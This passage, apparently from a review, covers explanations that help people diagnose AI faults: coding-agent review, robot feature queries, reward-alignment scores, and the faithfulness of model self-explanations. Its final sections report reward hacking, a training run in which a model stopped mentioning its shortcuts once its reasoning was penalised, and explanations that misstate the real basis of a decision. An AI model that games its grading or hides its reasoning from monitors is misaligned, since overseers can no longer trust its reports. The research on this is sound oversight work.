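Most developers look for such problems by reading. To review code, 63% compared it with the requirements and 56% inspected the diff, which shows the lines that have changed. Fewer relied on automated tests (38%) or another developer (21%). As agents produce more code, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up. About half said it was hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Half also said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

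Code review also misses some of what an agent does, because an agent may delete data or read a file of passwords without leaving any sign in the finished code. Only 20% of developers logged or audited agents' actions, and without a record it is hard to tell later which action caused the damage. Agents often ask permission before they act, but many developers approve these requests quickly. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

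When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, 35% of the 175 answers were requests for agents that show what they are doing and why. One developer wanted the agent to explain its changes before asking for approval. Developers stepped in most often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), which may be a problem with the instructions rather than the code. These figures come from volunteers describing their own habits, so they are better evidence of what developers find difficult than of how many errors developers miss.

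Only 12% of developers relied on another AI tool to review the code. Mahmud's chip-code tests suggest that those who do should read the tool's reasons as well as its verdict. In 94% of the 1,309 cases where AI reviewers correctly called code buggy, the explanation identified the real defect. But the weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, called 74% of the buggy modules buggy and correctly explained only 41% of them. A developer who acted on its incorrect explanations might have changed the wrong part of the code.

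Readers can also find out from a model's explanation that its verdict is wrong. In 15 of the responses that Mahmud collected, the model gave a verdict, then worked through the code in its explanation and reached the opposite conclusion. The model got all 15 right when it had to write its reasoning before the verdict.

### Understanding code that someone else wrote

A developer usually has to understand a program to repair it, but an agent can produce a working program that its user does not understand. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested this with 54 computer science students, who had up to 50 minutes to build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that edited the code directly. The other used a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

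Agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements. All the students then answered 12 questions about their own code without access to it.

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which names appear in your code? | 70.1% | 79.3% |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59.3% | 96.0% |
| What is this part of the code for? | 63.0% | 86.0% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74.1% | 75.0% |

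Agent users could barely recognise their own code, scoring close to the 50% that guessing between two snippets would give. They were also worse at saying what a part of the code was for, which is more worrying for later repairs. But they were just as good at predicting what a change would do, which is closer to what someone fixing a bug needs. The researchers suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that people can learn how a program behaves without knowing its code.

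To test whether students could work on the program without the agent, the researchers gave them 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. Agent users did about as well as chatbot users, apparently because two effects cancelled out. The researchers estimated that starting with more complete code raised agent users' scores by about 18 percentage points, while understanding it less well lowered them by about 20. Adding a feature differs from finding a fault, but both require knowing which part of the code to change.

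After each request, the agent gave its users a summary explaining what it had done, and they could review the changes before accepting them. All the agent users had these aids, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have understood even less without them. Only about seven of their 152 prompts were requests for an explanation of the code. Students who accepted changes one file at a time scored 77.7% on the questions, compared with 61.5% for those who accepted changes by sending the next prompt. However, the students who went file by file had also done better on a programming quiz before the experiment.

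## A robot arm that says what its instructions left unclear

A system can do exactly what its task specification says and still get the task wrong. People who search a model's reasoning for a planted error assume instead that the system made a mistake. Suppose someone teaches a robot arm to carry coffee across a desk by guiding it through the movement several times. She always keeps the cup level but passes the laptop at whatever distance is convenient. The robot learns that tilt matters but distance from the laptop doesn't. Later it carries a full cup close to the laptop. An engineer who checks the software finds no bug, because that path scores highest on the goal the robot learned.

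Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, developed a method for such cases in which the robot searches the demonstrations for a feature of the task that they left unclear, names it in a sentence, and asks for new demonstrations to clarify it. This explanation is unusual because it describes the robot's uncertainty rather than the reason for a decision, but it is still meant to help someone find and fix a fault.

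### Indifference or neglect

The robot compares possible paths by their features, such as how upright the cup stays, how high it is above the table, and how far it is from the laptop and from any person nearby. Each feature φ has a weight θ, and the reward for a path is the weighted sum:

R = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θₖφₖ

A large positive weight on laptop distance makes the robot keep away from the laptop, and a weight of zero lets it pass at any distance. The weights specify the task, and the robot has to infer them from the demonstrations.

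Standard methods assume that people aim for high-reward paths, with some random error, and take equal care over every feature. Merker and colleagues drop the assumption of equal care. They give each feature its own attention parameter β, so that the probability of someone demonstrating a particular path is proportional to

exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + … + βₖθₖφₖ).

Here θ is how much the person cares about a feature, and β is how consistently the demonstrations reflect it. The demonstrations depend only on the product of the two. Someone who doesn't care about the laptop (θ = 0) would therefore produce the same scatter of distances as someone who cares a lot but was busy watching the cup (β = 0). More demonstrations of the same sort would not distinguish them.

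### From five demonstrations to a question

People tend to keep a feature steady when they pay attention to it, so the method searches for features that vary a lot. In this invented example, someone has demonstrated the coffee task five times.

| Demonstration | Cup tilt (degrees) | Distance to laptop (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 45 |
| 3 | 2 | 20 |
| 4 | 4 | 38 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Variance | 0.7 | 247 |

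The tilt hardly changes, while the distance ranges from 10 to 45 centimetres. The two variances can't be compared directly, because they depend on the units. Measured in metres, the distance has a variance of only 0.0247, which is less than the variance of the tilt. Merker and colleagues therefore simulate some demonstrators who attend to a feature and others who ignore it, and record how much the feature varies in each case.

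Suppose these simulations show that a tilt variance of 0.7 is 20 times as likely from people who attend to tilt as from people who ignore it. Suppose also that a distance variance of 247 is 15 times as likely from people who ignore the laptop as from people who attend to it. The method then compares every possible set of neglected features:

| Neglected features | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|
| None | 20 × 1 = 20 |
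| Tilt only | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Laptop distance only | 20 × 15 = 300 |
| Both | 1 × 15 = 15 |

If all four possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the person neglected only the laptop is 300/336, or about 89%.

Irrelevant features also vary a lot. For example, nobody controls how far the cup is from an apple on the table, and asking about the apple would waste the person's time. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, judge which features a typical person would consider necessary for the task, and excluded the others.

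The robot then puts the neglected feature into a fixed template: "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop." This explanation is faithful almost by design, because the named feature comes directly from the calculation that prompted the question.

The person now gives new demonstrations with the laptop in mind. If the arm stays well clear of the laptop in all of them, the weight on laptop distance should rise. If the distances are still scattered, it is more likely that the person doesn't care about laptop distance, because the person is unlikely to have overlooked the laptop this time. The robot learns from both the old and new demonstrations. For the old ones, it sets β low for laptop distance and high for the other features, and for the new ones it does the opposite. It therefore learns about tilt mostly from the old demonstrations and about the laptop mostly from the new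 ones.

### Twelve people and a real arm

Merker and colleagues tested the request for new demonstrations with 12 people, who guided a real robot arm carrying a mug. The researchers told participants in advance that the mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. The robot started from a fixed set of demonstrations that neglected the distance to a person in one task and to a laptop in the other.

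Each participant did both tasks under three conditions and gave three demonstrations each time. In the first condition, they received only a request to demonstrate the movement. In the second, the robot first followed the path it currently ranked highest. In the third, the explanation condition, the request named the neglected feature. An experimenter read the requests aloud.

| | No guidance | Watching the robot | Hearing the explanation |
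|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload (0–100) | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| People who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The first row shows how much better or worse the robot's chosen paths became, judged by the true objectives. Only the explanation led to an improvement, and it did significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001). But the gain was only 0.021, about 2% of the range from the worst available path to the best.

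The gain also depended on how the robot processed the demonstrations. In the main analysis, the robot gave extra weight to the neglected feature only in the explanation condition, because only people in that condition had been asked to attend to it. When the researchers removed this weighting, the explanation condition scored −0.017, almost the same as no guidance. When they applied it to all three conditions, the explanation condition was still slightly ahead, but the differences were no longer significant. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the robot's assumption about what people were attending to. The explanation makes that assumption reasonable, since people who heard it overwhelmingly reported emphasising the right feature, whereas people who watched the robot often misidentified the problem.

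The sentence changed how people moved the arm, though not always as intended. They controlled the features it didn't mention less closely. When it mentioned the distance to a person, distances from the laptop varied more than three times as much between participants as they did without guidance. The average for the named feature barely changed, but participants again differed more from one another. The researchers found that people read the sentence in two ways. Some took it as a request to show a safe working distance and moved closer to the laptop, while others kept as far away as they could.

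Hearing the explanation did not significantly reduce workload, perhaps because guiding the arm by hand takes the same physical effort either way. Some people who preferred watching the robot said a visible path gave them something concrete to correct.

The coffee task suited an explanation in words because it has only four features, all easy to name. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) distinguish explanations that name a reward's features from those that show the behaviour it produces. They predicted that naming features would work better in simple settings and showing behaviour in complex ones, and they proposed an experiment to test this.

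### If the robot names the wrong feature

In the study with the real arm, the researchers supplied the feature named in the explanation, so it was always the right one. The robot had to find the neglected feature itself only in simulation. There it learned the true reward faster than when it asked about random features, and almost as well as when it was given the right answer. But the simulated demonstrators followed the formula that the method assumes, and real people may not.

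Judging by the participants' behaviour, people would probably take less care over the laptop if the robot asked about the person when the real problem was the laptop. The robot would also discount whatever their new demonstrations showed about the laptop. The study could not show whether people would notice the mistake and ignore the request.

In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), people watched two simulated paths side by side and chose the one they preferred, ten times per task, instead of guiding the arm. The robot could use its diagnosis of the neglected feature internally, by discarding what the demonstrations had suggested about that feature and then choosing pairs of paths that differed in it. It could also tell the person which feature to compare.

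Twelve people tried the robot with each use of the diagnosis alone, with both and with neither. The two uses helped the robot learn the true reward about equally well, and combining them worked best. Workload scores fell from about 25 to 17 when people were told which feature to compare, but the robot's internal use of the diagnosis had no effect on workload. Even so, people did not significantly prefer the versions with the explanation.

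This design separates the effect of the explanation from that of the robot's choice of questions, but perhaps not fully from that of how the robot interprets the answers. When the robot gives the explanation, the researchers' method also has it assume that people compared the paths on the named feature alone.

That assumption caused problems in simulations with one neglected feature. The explanation helped at first, but performance then declined because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature, and another preferred to balance all the objectives.

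The diagnosis was again always correct for the human participants. In the simulations, it sometimes wrongly flagged a feature that the demonstrations had taught well. The robot then discarded good information and performed worse at first, until the answers to its questions made up for the loss.

### Features that are not on the list

Even a perfect diagnosis can only identify a feature that the robot already measures. If its list of features covers only the laptop, table, cup and person, the robot will never ask about a phone next to the laptop, even when the coffee comes close to it.

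People can supply missing features themselves. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to edit the list of features in response to typed corrections. If someone types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the system can add distance to the laptop, broaden it to cover all electronics, and remove an irrelevant feature such as distance to a bowl. It then learns the weights from demonstrations as before. In seven simulated navigation tasks, where 1 is the best score, it scored between 0.91 and 1.00, while an earlier method that could only add features scored between 0.59 and 1.00.

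Twelve people then typed corrections to a simulated arm over five rounds. They rated the system above the add-only method for task performance and for how well it understood what they meant. But the researchers showed them the ideal path next to the robot's, which made the mistake easy to see. At home, people would have to notice the mistake themselves before correcting it. The researchers also warn that the language model relies on common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or unusual ones.

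### Explanations that people can edit

*Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes an older system in which an agent explained its actions and people could correct the explanations. The agent played a clone of the video game *Super Mario Bros.* A user could pause the game and ask why the agent had chosen one action or hadn't chosen another. The system answered with a template that listed two important features of the scene, how safe the action was, the action itself and the immediate goal.

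The user repaired the behaviour by changing these entries with dropdown menus. For example, if the agent kept running into an enemy, the user could replace "run right" with "jump right" and "make progress" with "kill an enemy". The agent then practised in similar situations for 5 to 30 seconds and updated its behaviour in those situations.

Thirteen people with no expertise in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used to train the agent, tried to fix three faults that kept it from finishing a level. Twelve got the agent to the end of the level, and fixing the three faults took 25 minutes on average. Only eight could make every change they wanted, partly because the agent's list of features was too limited. The study had no comparison group, so it does not show whether people could have managed without the explanations, using only the menus.

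The researchers think a misspecified reward caused two of the three faults. To repair the agent, they adjusted its reward and trained eight new versions, each of which took three to seven hours. Six versions fixed two of the three faults, and the other two fixed none. The researchers attribute the remaining fault to the agent's inaccurate model of the game, though they say they need a better way to establish causes.

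Participants most often said that the most helpful part of the comparison between actions was the statement of how the scene would have to differ for the agent to take the action they had suggested.

### Pictures of the world the agent expected

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that conveys this kind of information in images. The agent has a world model, which predicts the scene that will follow an action. A second model is trained to predict the scene before an action from the action and the scene after it. When the agent does something unwanted, the user specifies the right action. The first model predicts the result of that action, and the second uses this prediction to generate an earlier scene in which the agent would have chosen it.

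In an online experiment, 70 people watched an agent fail to make coffee in a grid-like game. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had changed one thing in the agent's surroundings. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with an image of the scene the agent had expected. To identify the cause of each failure, people picked one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a random guess had a one in 16 chance of being right.

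| What the researchers changed | Correct without images | Correct with images |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the task didn't need | 3.0% | 27.0% |
| Moved a necessary object | 33.3% | 86.5% |
| Blocked a necessary object | 27.3% | 62.2% |
| Removed a necessary object | 42.4% | 83.8% |
| All scenarios | 26.5% | 64.9% |

The images did not slow people down, and people who saw them reported a lower workload. They also reported more trust, although the agent had gone wrong in every scenario.

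The setting suited this kind of explanation especially well. Singh and colleagues had deliberately trained each agent in a single fixed layout, so that any change would disrupt it. The expected scene was likely to resemble that layout, so people could find the cause by spotting the difference. An agent trained in many layouts might not have such a definite expected scene. The fault was in the surroundings rather than the agent's goal, so the study supports the claim about error diagnosis but doesn't test it on task specifications. Participants also didn't have to get the agent working again.

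### A score for the reward itself

Experts who write a reward by hand can also specify the wrong goal. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with sensible-looking rewards for a self-driving car: 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that completes nine trips out of ten safely and crashes on the tenth averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, which is more than a parked car gets, but most people would rather leave such a car parked.

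The researchers propose a score for how well a reward matches a person's preferences. The person ranks several examples of behaviour, the reward ranks the same examples, and the score compares the two rankings pair by pair. When there are no ties, it is

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs.

The driving example has four kinds of behaviour (always safe, safe nine times in ten, parked, and crashed), which make six pairs. The reward's ranking differs from the person's on only one pair, the parked car and the car that sometimes crashes. The score is therefore (5 − 1) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.67, where 1 means complete agreement and −1 complete disagreement.

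Eleven people with experience in reinforcement learning repeatedly chose between two rewards for an agent in a simple game about finding food and water. They could see how an expert had supposedly ranked 12 examples of play. They chose the reward that trained the better agent 65% of the time when they had only the rewards and this ranking, 93% when they also had the alignment score, and 95% when they had both the score and a plot comparing the rankings. Their average workload on a seven-point scale fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the score and to 1.83 with both.

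These results are less surprising given that the researchers generated the expert's ranking from the same measure of success they later used to judge the choices, so people could probably do well just by picking the reward with the higher score. In practice, someone has to rank the examples first. The score also shows only that something is wrong, not what it is. Most participants liked the plot best, and one explained that it showed exactly which examples the reward had ranked differently from the expert.

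In a harder test from *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated spacecraft that had to land on a pad. Agents trained with these rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the score, and 20% of the time otherwise (p = 0.042). Only five people worked without the score. Their 20% average had a standard error just as large, which implies that one of their rewards worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. Practitioners who saw the score still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

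### What the words add

None of these studies compared a sentence with the same information in another form. In the coffee study, only the explanation identified the neglected feature, so its advantage may have nothing to do with language. A red outline around the laptop might have worked as well. Merker and colleagues point out that a robot could express its question in any medium. Vasconcelos and colleagues compared two forms of the same information in their maze experiments and found that people over-relied on the AI less with a highlighted path than with written directions.

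Words have some advantages over pictures. An outline around the laptop can draw attention to it, but it can't easily convey that the robot is unsure how much distance matters. Some features, such as how upright a cup stays throughout a movement, are easier to name than to draw. People can also reply in the same form, as they did when they typed corrections to the simulated arm.

Words can also be ambiguous, as the two readings of the sentence about the laptop show. Merker and colleagues suggest combining the feature's name with a picture of the intended behaviour. Their follow-up came close to this, since people read the feature's name and then watched two paths they could compare.

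A sentence also helps only if the listener knows what its terms refer to. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) collected 446 requests for help that people wrote on a robot's behalf and tested how well listeners could act on them. Novices did worse than experts with both these requests and ones written by a language model. In a hardware-repair task, novices succeeded more often when the request described what a component looked like. Most people can act on "distance to the laptop" immediately, but the *Super Mario* explanations contained phrases such as "EnemyDistanceX is f3", which mean little to anyone who hasn't learned the system's codes.

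## Does a model's account of itself predict what it does?

The robot's sentence about the laptop came directly from the calculation that had prompted its question. A language model's explanation of its own answer has no similar link to whatever produced that answer, so anyone who wants to use the explanation to repair a fault or contest a decision first needs evidence that it is faithful.

One way to get that evidence is to change the input and check whether the model behaves as its explanation implies. Researchers use "simulatability" to mean how well someone who has read an explanation can predict what the model will do on new inputs.

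### Two predictions about a changed case

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a measure on this idea in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. A model answers a question about a case and explains its answer. A predictor, another language model in their experiments, receives the case, the answer and a slightly different case, and predicts the first model's answer to the different one. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. The first model then answers the different case, and the researchers score both predictions against that answer.

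Suppose the used-car model rates a listing as overpriced and its explanation cites the high mileage. The changed listing has half the mileage and the same photographs. A predictor that has read the explanation will probably expect the verdict "fairly priced". The explanation has helped if the model does change its verdict, but it has misled the predictor if the verdict stays "overpriced" because the model is reacting to the showroom in the photographs.

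Over many cases, let A₀ be the share of correct predictions without explanations and A₁ the share with them. The plain difference A₁ − A₀ understates the benefit when the predictor does well unaided, since a predictor that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most ten points. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide by the room for improvement, and call the result the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

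NSG = (A₁ − A₀) ÷ (1 − A₀)

In an invented example, a predictor is right about 70 of 100 changed listings without explanations and 82 with them. It gains 12 points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 0.12 ÷ 0.30 = 0.40. A predictor that went from 90 to 94 would also score 0.40. If the explanations lowered the first predictor's score from 70 to 64, the NSG would be −0.06 ÷ 0.30 = −0.20. The measure becomes erratic when accuracy without explanations is already close to 100%. For a predictor that starts at 97, each additional correct prediction raises the NSG by about 0.33.

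The result also depends on which changes the researchers try. Some earlier tests inserted random words, and others altered one feature at a time. When Mayne and colleagues tried altering one feature at a time in medical records, they got a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. For their own test, they instead used real records that differed from the original in at most two features.

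### Eighteen models, 7,000 pairs

The researchers tested 18 models on 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. Six datasets contained yes-or-no questions about a person, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to leave. The seventh contained dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. Five language models made the predictions, and the table gives their average results for some of the 18 models tested.

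| Model that explained itself | Predictions right without explanation | Predictions right with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
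| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations improved predictions for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%). Very small models explained themselves worst. Among the commercial models, larger ones did no better than smaller ones, and letting a model reason for longer made little difference.

A model can have a high NSG and still give poor answers. Qwen 3 32B had the second-highest NSG, but on the six datasets with a known right answer it was right only 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Its explanations helped the predictors foresee its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

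The explanations helped partly because, without them, the predictors overestimated how often the small change would alter the answer. When the answer stayed the same, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time without the explanation and 18% with it. The size of the gain therefore depends partly on the predictor. The two strongest, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, made this mistake less often and gained only about five points from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

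For the Qwen models, the researchers could also compare the explanation written for the user with the model's written reasoning. The explanations improved predictions more, even though they averaged 135 words and the reasoning averaged 722. When asked for an explanation, the model is being asked to name what mattered, whereas a predictor given the full reasoning has to find it.

### What a model adds by explaining itself

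Perhaps any sensible explanation of the answer would have helped as much, whoever wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family. They used the three strongest models in each family, and each predictor came from a different family from both the model it was predicting and the model that wrote the explanation.

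| Family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another family's explanation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In all five families, a model's own explanations helped predict its answers better than another model's explanations did, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed how recently the employee had joined, while Claude's cited several factors, including low pay and a junior position. When the researchers switched to an employee with more education and longer service, the two models gave different answers. All five predictors got each model's answer right after reading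 that model's own explanation and wrong after reading the other's.

The researchers conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves, which an outside observer can't get from the models' answers alone. The Gemma models had an advantage in explaining themselves even though they don't write out their reasoning, and GPT-5.2 had an advantage of 8.9 points with its reasoning switched off. The advantage therefore can't come only from a model rereading its own written reasoning, which other models don't see.

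This counts against the strongest version of the view in *From Plausible to Actionable*, that a model explaining itself has no access to how it reached its answer. But it could happen without the model observing its own workings. A model that has learned to associate short service with leaving will tend to use short service in its predictions and to mention it when asked for reasons. Its explanation would then fit its behaviour better than an outsider's would, because the explanation and the behaviour come from the same learned associations.

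The advantage is also small. Explanations by unrelated models produced 88% to 95% of the gain that models' own explanations did. The predictors therefore benefited mostly from a reasonable account of why any competent model might give that answer.

### When people make the predictions

These predictors were all language models, so the results show that explanations contain useful information, but not whether people can use it. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave the test to 28 volunteers, most of them frequent users of language models. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

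Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Using Mayne and colleagues' formula, the accuracy figures give an NSG of 0.020 ÷ 0.386, or about 5%. Even 5% may overstate the explanations' effect, because nobody made a second round of predictions without an explanation, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. Practice could also explain some of the added confidence, but probably not all 1.17 points.

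The explanations helped more with some follow-up questions than with others. When the follow-up repeated the original question with some background facts added, accuracy rose from 76% without explanations to 82% with them. When language models had written the follow-ups, accuracy hardly changed. People did worst on follow-ups that reversed a condition. For example, GPT-4 had said that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley, partly because of their shape and weight, and the follow-up asked whether they could if someone modified them to match. On these questions, people scored 36% without explanations and 40% with them, both worse than guessing.

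The participants' comments suggest why. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion people could apply to the follow-up, such as a rule about who qualifies for free school lunches. They often did not help when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation had not discussed. Sometimes they misled people, as when one participant read that mail carriers have a safer job than some others and inferred from this what GPT-4 would say about police officers. Hong and Roth present this as an example of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's answer.

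Two language models also made the predictions. The explanations improved their scores far more than the people's, by about 30 points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1. However, the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong prediction, and the people could not. In one typical comparison, GPT-3.5 guessed on 44% of the questions without the explanation and 77% with it, while its accuracy when it guessed rose only from 81% to 85%. Its score rose mostly because it guessed more often. If its accuracy had stayed at 81%, its score would still have risen by about 27 of the 30 points.

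The weaker judge's predictions matched people's about 60% of the time, compared with roughly 50% expected by chance. Language models are therefore doubtful substitutes for human readers in this test, and people may gain much less from the same text than Mayne and colleagues measured. The two studies can't settle this, because they used different questions and GPT-4 is much older than most of the models in the larger study. A fair comparison would give people the 7,000 pairs, or a sample of them.

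### A good average and a dishonest explanation

Even a large average gain is weak evidence that a particular explanation helps. If explanations correct 18 of every 100 predictions and make eight others wrong, accuracy rises by ten percentage points, but a person reading one of those eight explanations has no way of knowing that it misled them.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors make the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases for the models they list, with the highest rate for the smallest Qwen model. The label is a little strong because it does not require that the predictors were right beforehand, so some of these cases may just have been hard to predict. Predictors also cannot reliably predict a model that answers the same question differently on different occasions, however honest its explanation. For two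 models, the researchers estimated that this inconsistency accounted for less than half of the shortfall from a perfect score.

In one of their examples, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue, and explained that when the numbers are equal it is better not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 made the car swerve, which again killed the men. Its choice did not follow the principle it had stated, and apparently depended on the victims' sex instead. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. This kind of mismatch would matter a great deal in an appeal against a decision.

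In the income-prediction task, changes in race, sex or age did not make a misleading explanation more likely, but changes in education and occupation did. In the breast cancer task, changing whether the patient had received radiation therapy made a misleading explanation 83% more likely. The researchers think most of the unfaithfulness reflects the difficulty of putting complicated judgments into words, and they see no sign of a general effort to conceal bias. There were exceptions. In one income prediction, Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, but the model changed its answer when these changed.

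The average NSG also differed greatly by subject, at 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on the self-driving dilemmas. Every Gemma model's explanations of its moral choices made the predictions worse, and for Gemma 3 12B the NSG was −30.4%. A developer who tested the model on medical records and then relied on its explanations of ethical decisions would have been seriously misled.

A score can be high even when the explanations omit exactly what someone needs to know, and more data would not fix this. Suppose a used-car model judges 97 listings in 100 by their mileage and calls the other three overpriced because a rival dealer posted them. Its explanations always cite the mileage. A predictor that was right about 70 of 100 changed listings without these explanations might be right about 97 with them, which gives an NSG of 0.27 ÷ 0.30 = 0.90. It would still be wrong about the three listings whose sellers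 had good reason to complain. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes the average case and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. They also note that the models they tested had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons.

Testing a single explanation directly can reveal more about it. Swapping the men and women took one extra query and refuted the stated principle. An explanation that still predicts the model's answers after several such changes deserves more trust, though another change might show it to be wrong. To run such a test, the seller of a rejected car would need access to the model and would have to guess which change to make.

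A model's confidence is a weak guide to which of its explanations to trust. The researchers had each model rate its confidence as high, medium or low. With Claude Opus 4.5, explanations improved predictions by 16.8 points when its confidence was high and by 8.9 when it was medium. The other commercial models showed the same tendency. But confidence did not indicate whether the answers were right. Across all the models, 57% of high-confidence answers and 58% of medium-confidence answers were correct.

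### What a penalty did to the evidence

Tests of this kind assume that training has not encouraged a model to leave things out, but it can easily do so by mistake. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacks was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacks are ways of earning a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task.

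Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run. Anyone monitoring the model by reading its reasoning would have seen a great improvement. But features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

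The 61% fall refers to wording, not to the number of shortcuts that the model admitted to. If the model took 100 shortcuts in some set of tasks at the start, and that number rose in line with the 26% increase in suspicious features, then the shortcuts it did not mention would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46 (126 × 0.364), while those it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80. On these assumptions, the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but much more briefly or in other words.

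Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from the grader. The hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty caused the drop. Both runs were small, and the analysed one was not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other training. A drop is still what one would expect, because when admitting a shortcut is penalised, training can reduce the penalty by removing either the shortcut or the admission. Google gives the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

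The same thing could happen, without any accident, to explanations written for users. If people rate them and a developer trains the model on the ratings, the model will learn to write plausible explanations, whether or not they are faithful. Mayne and colleagues suggest that a model could be trained on its NSG. This would at least reward explanations that match the model's behaviour, but only for the kinds of change the developer thought to include. The score would also lose much of its value as an independent test.

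Some models can also control their reasoning more than others. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on this than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark did not yet exist. A model with such control could more easily leave something out of its reasoning, although a high score does not show that it does.

### Rewarding an honest report

OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid penalizing a model for admitting a fault. The model answers as usual, then writes a separate report, or "confession", on whether it followed its instructions in letter and in spirit. Training rewards the report only for honesty, and the report does not affect the reward for the answer. Admitting to cheating on a task therefore does not lower the model's reward, whereas in Google's accidental run it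 would have lowered the score.

Researchers trained a version of GPT-5 in this way and tested it on situations unlike those in its training, including ones that could lead it to invent facts, ignore instructions or exploit the grading. When the model misbehaved in its answer, its report often disclosed this. Training made the reports only modestly more honest, partly because they were often honest to begin with.

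The method works only if telling the truth is easier than inventing a cover story that the grader will believe. That is plausible for blatant misconduct, such as editing a test so that a program passes. It is less certain for misconduct that the grader can't detect, since a false denial would then get the same reward as an honest admission. A model also can't report a fault that it doesn't recognise. If it treats an invented fact as true or misreads an instruction, even an honest report will leave out the error.

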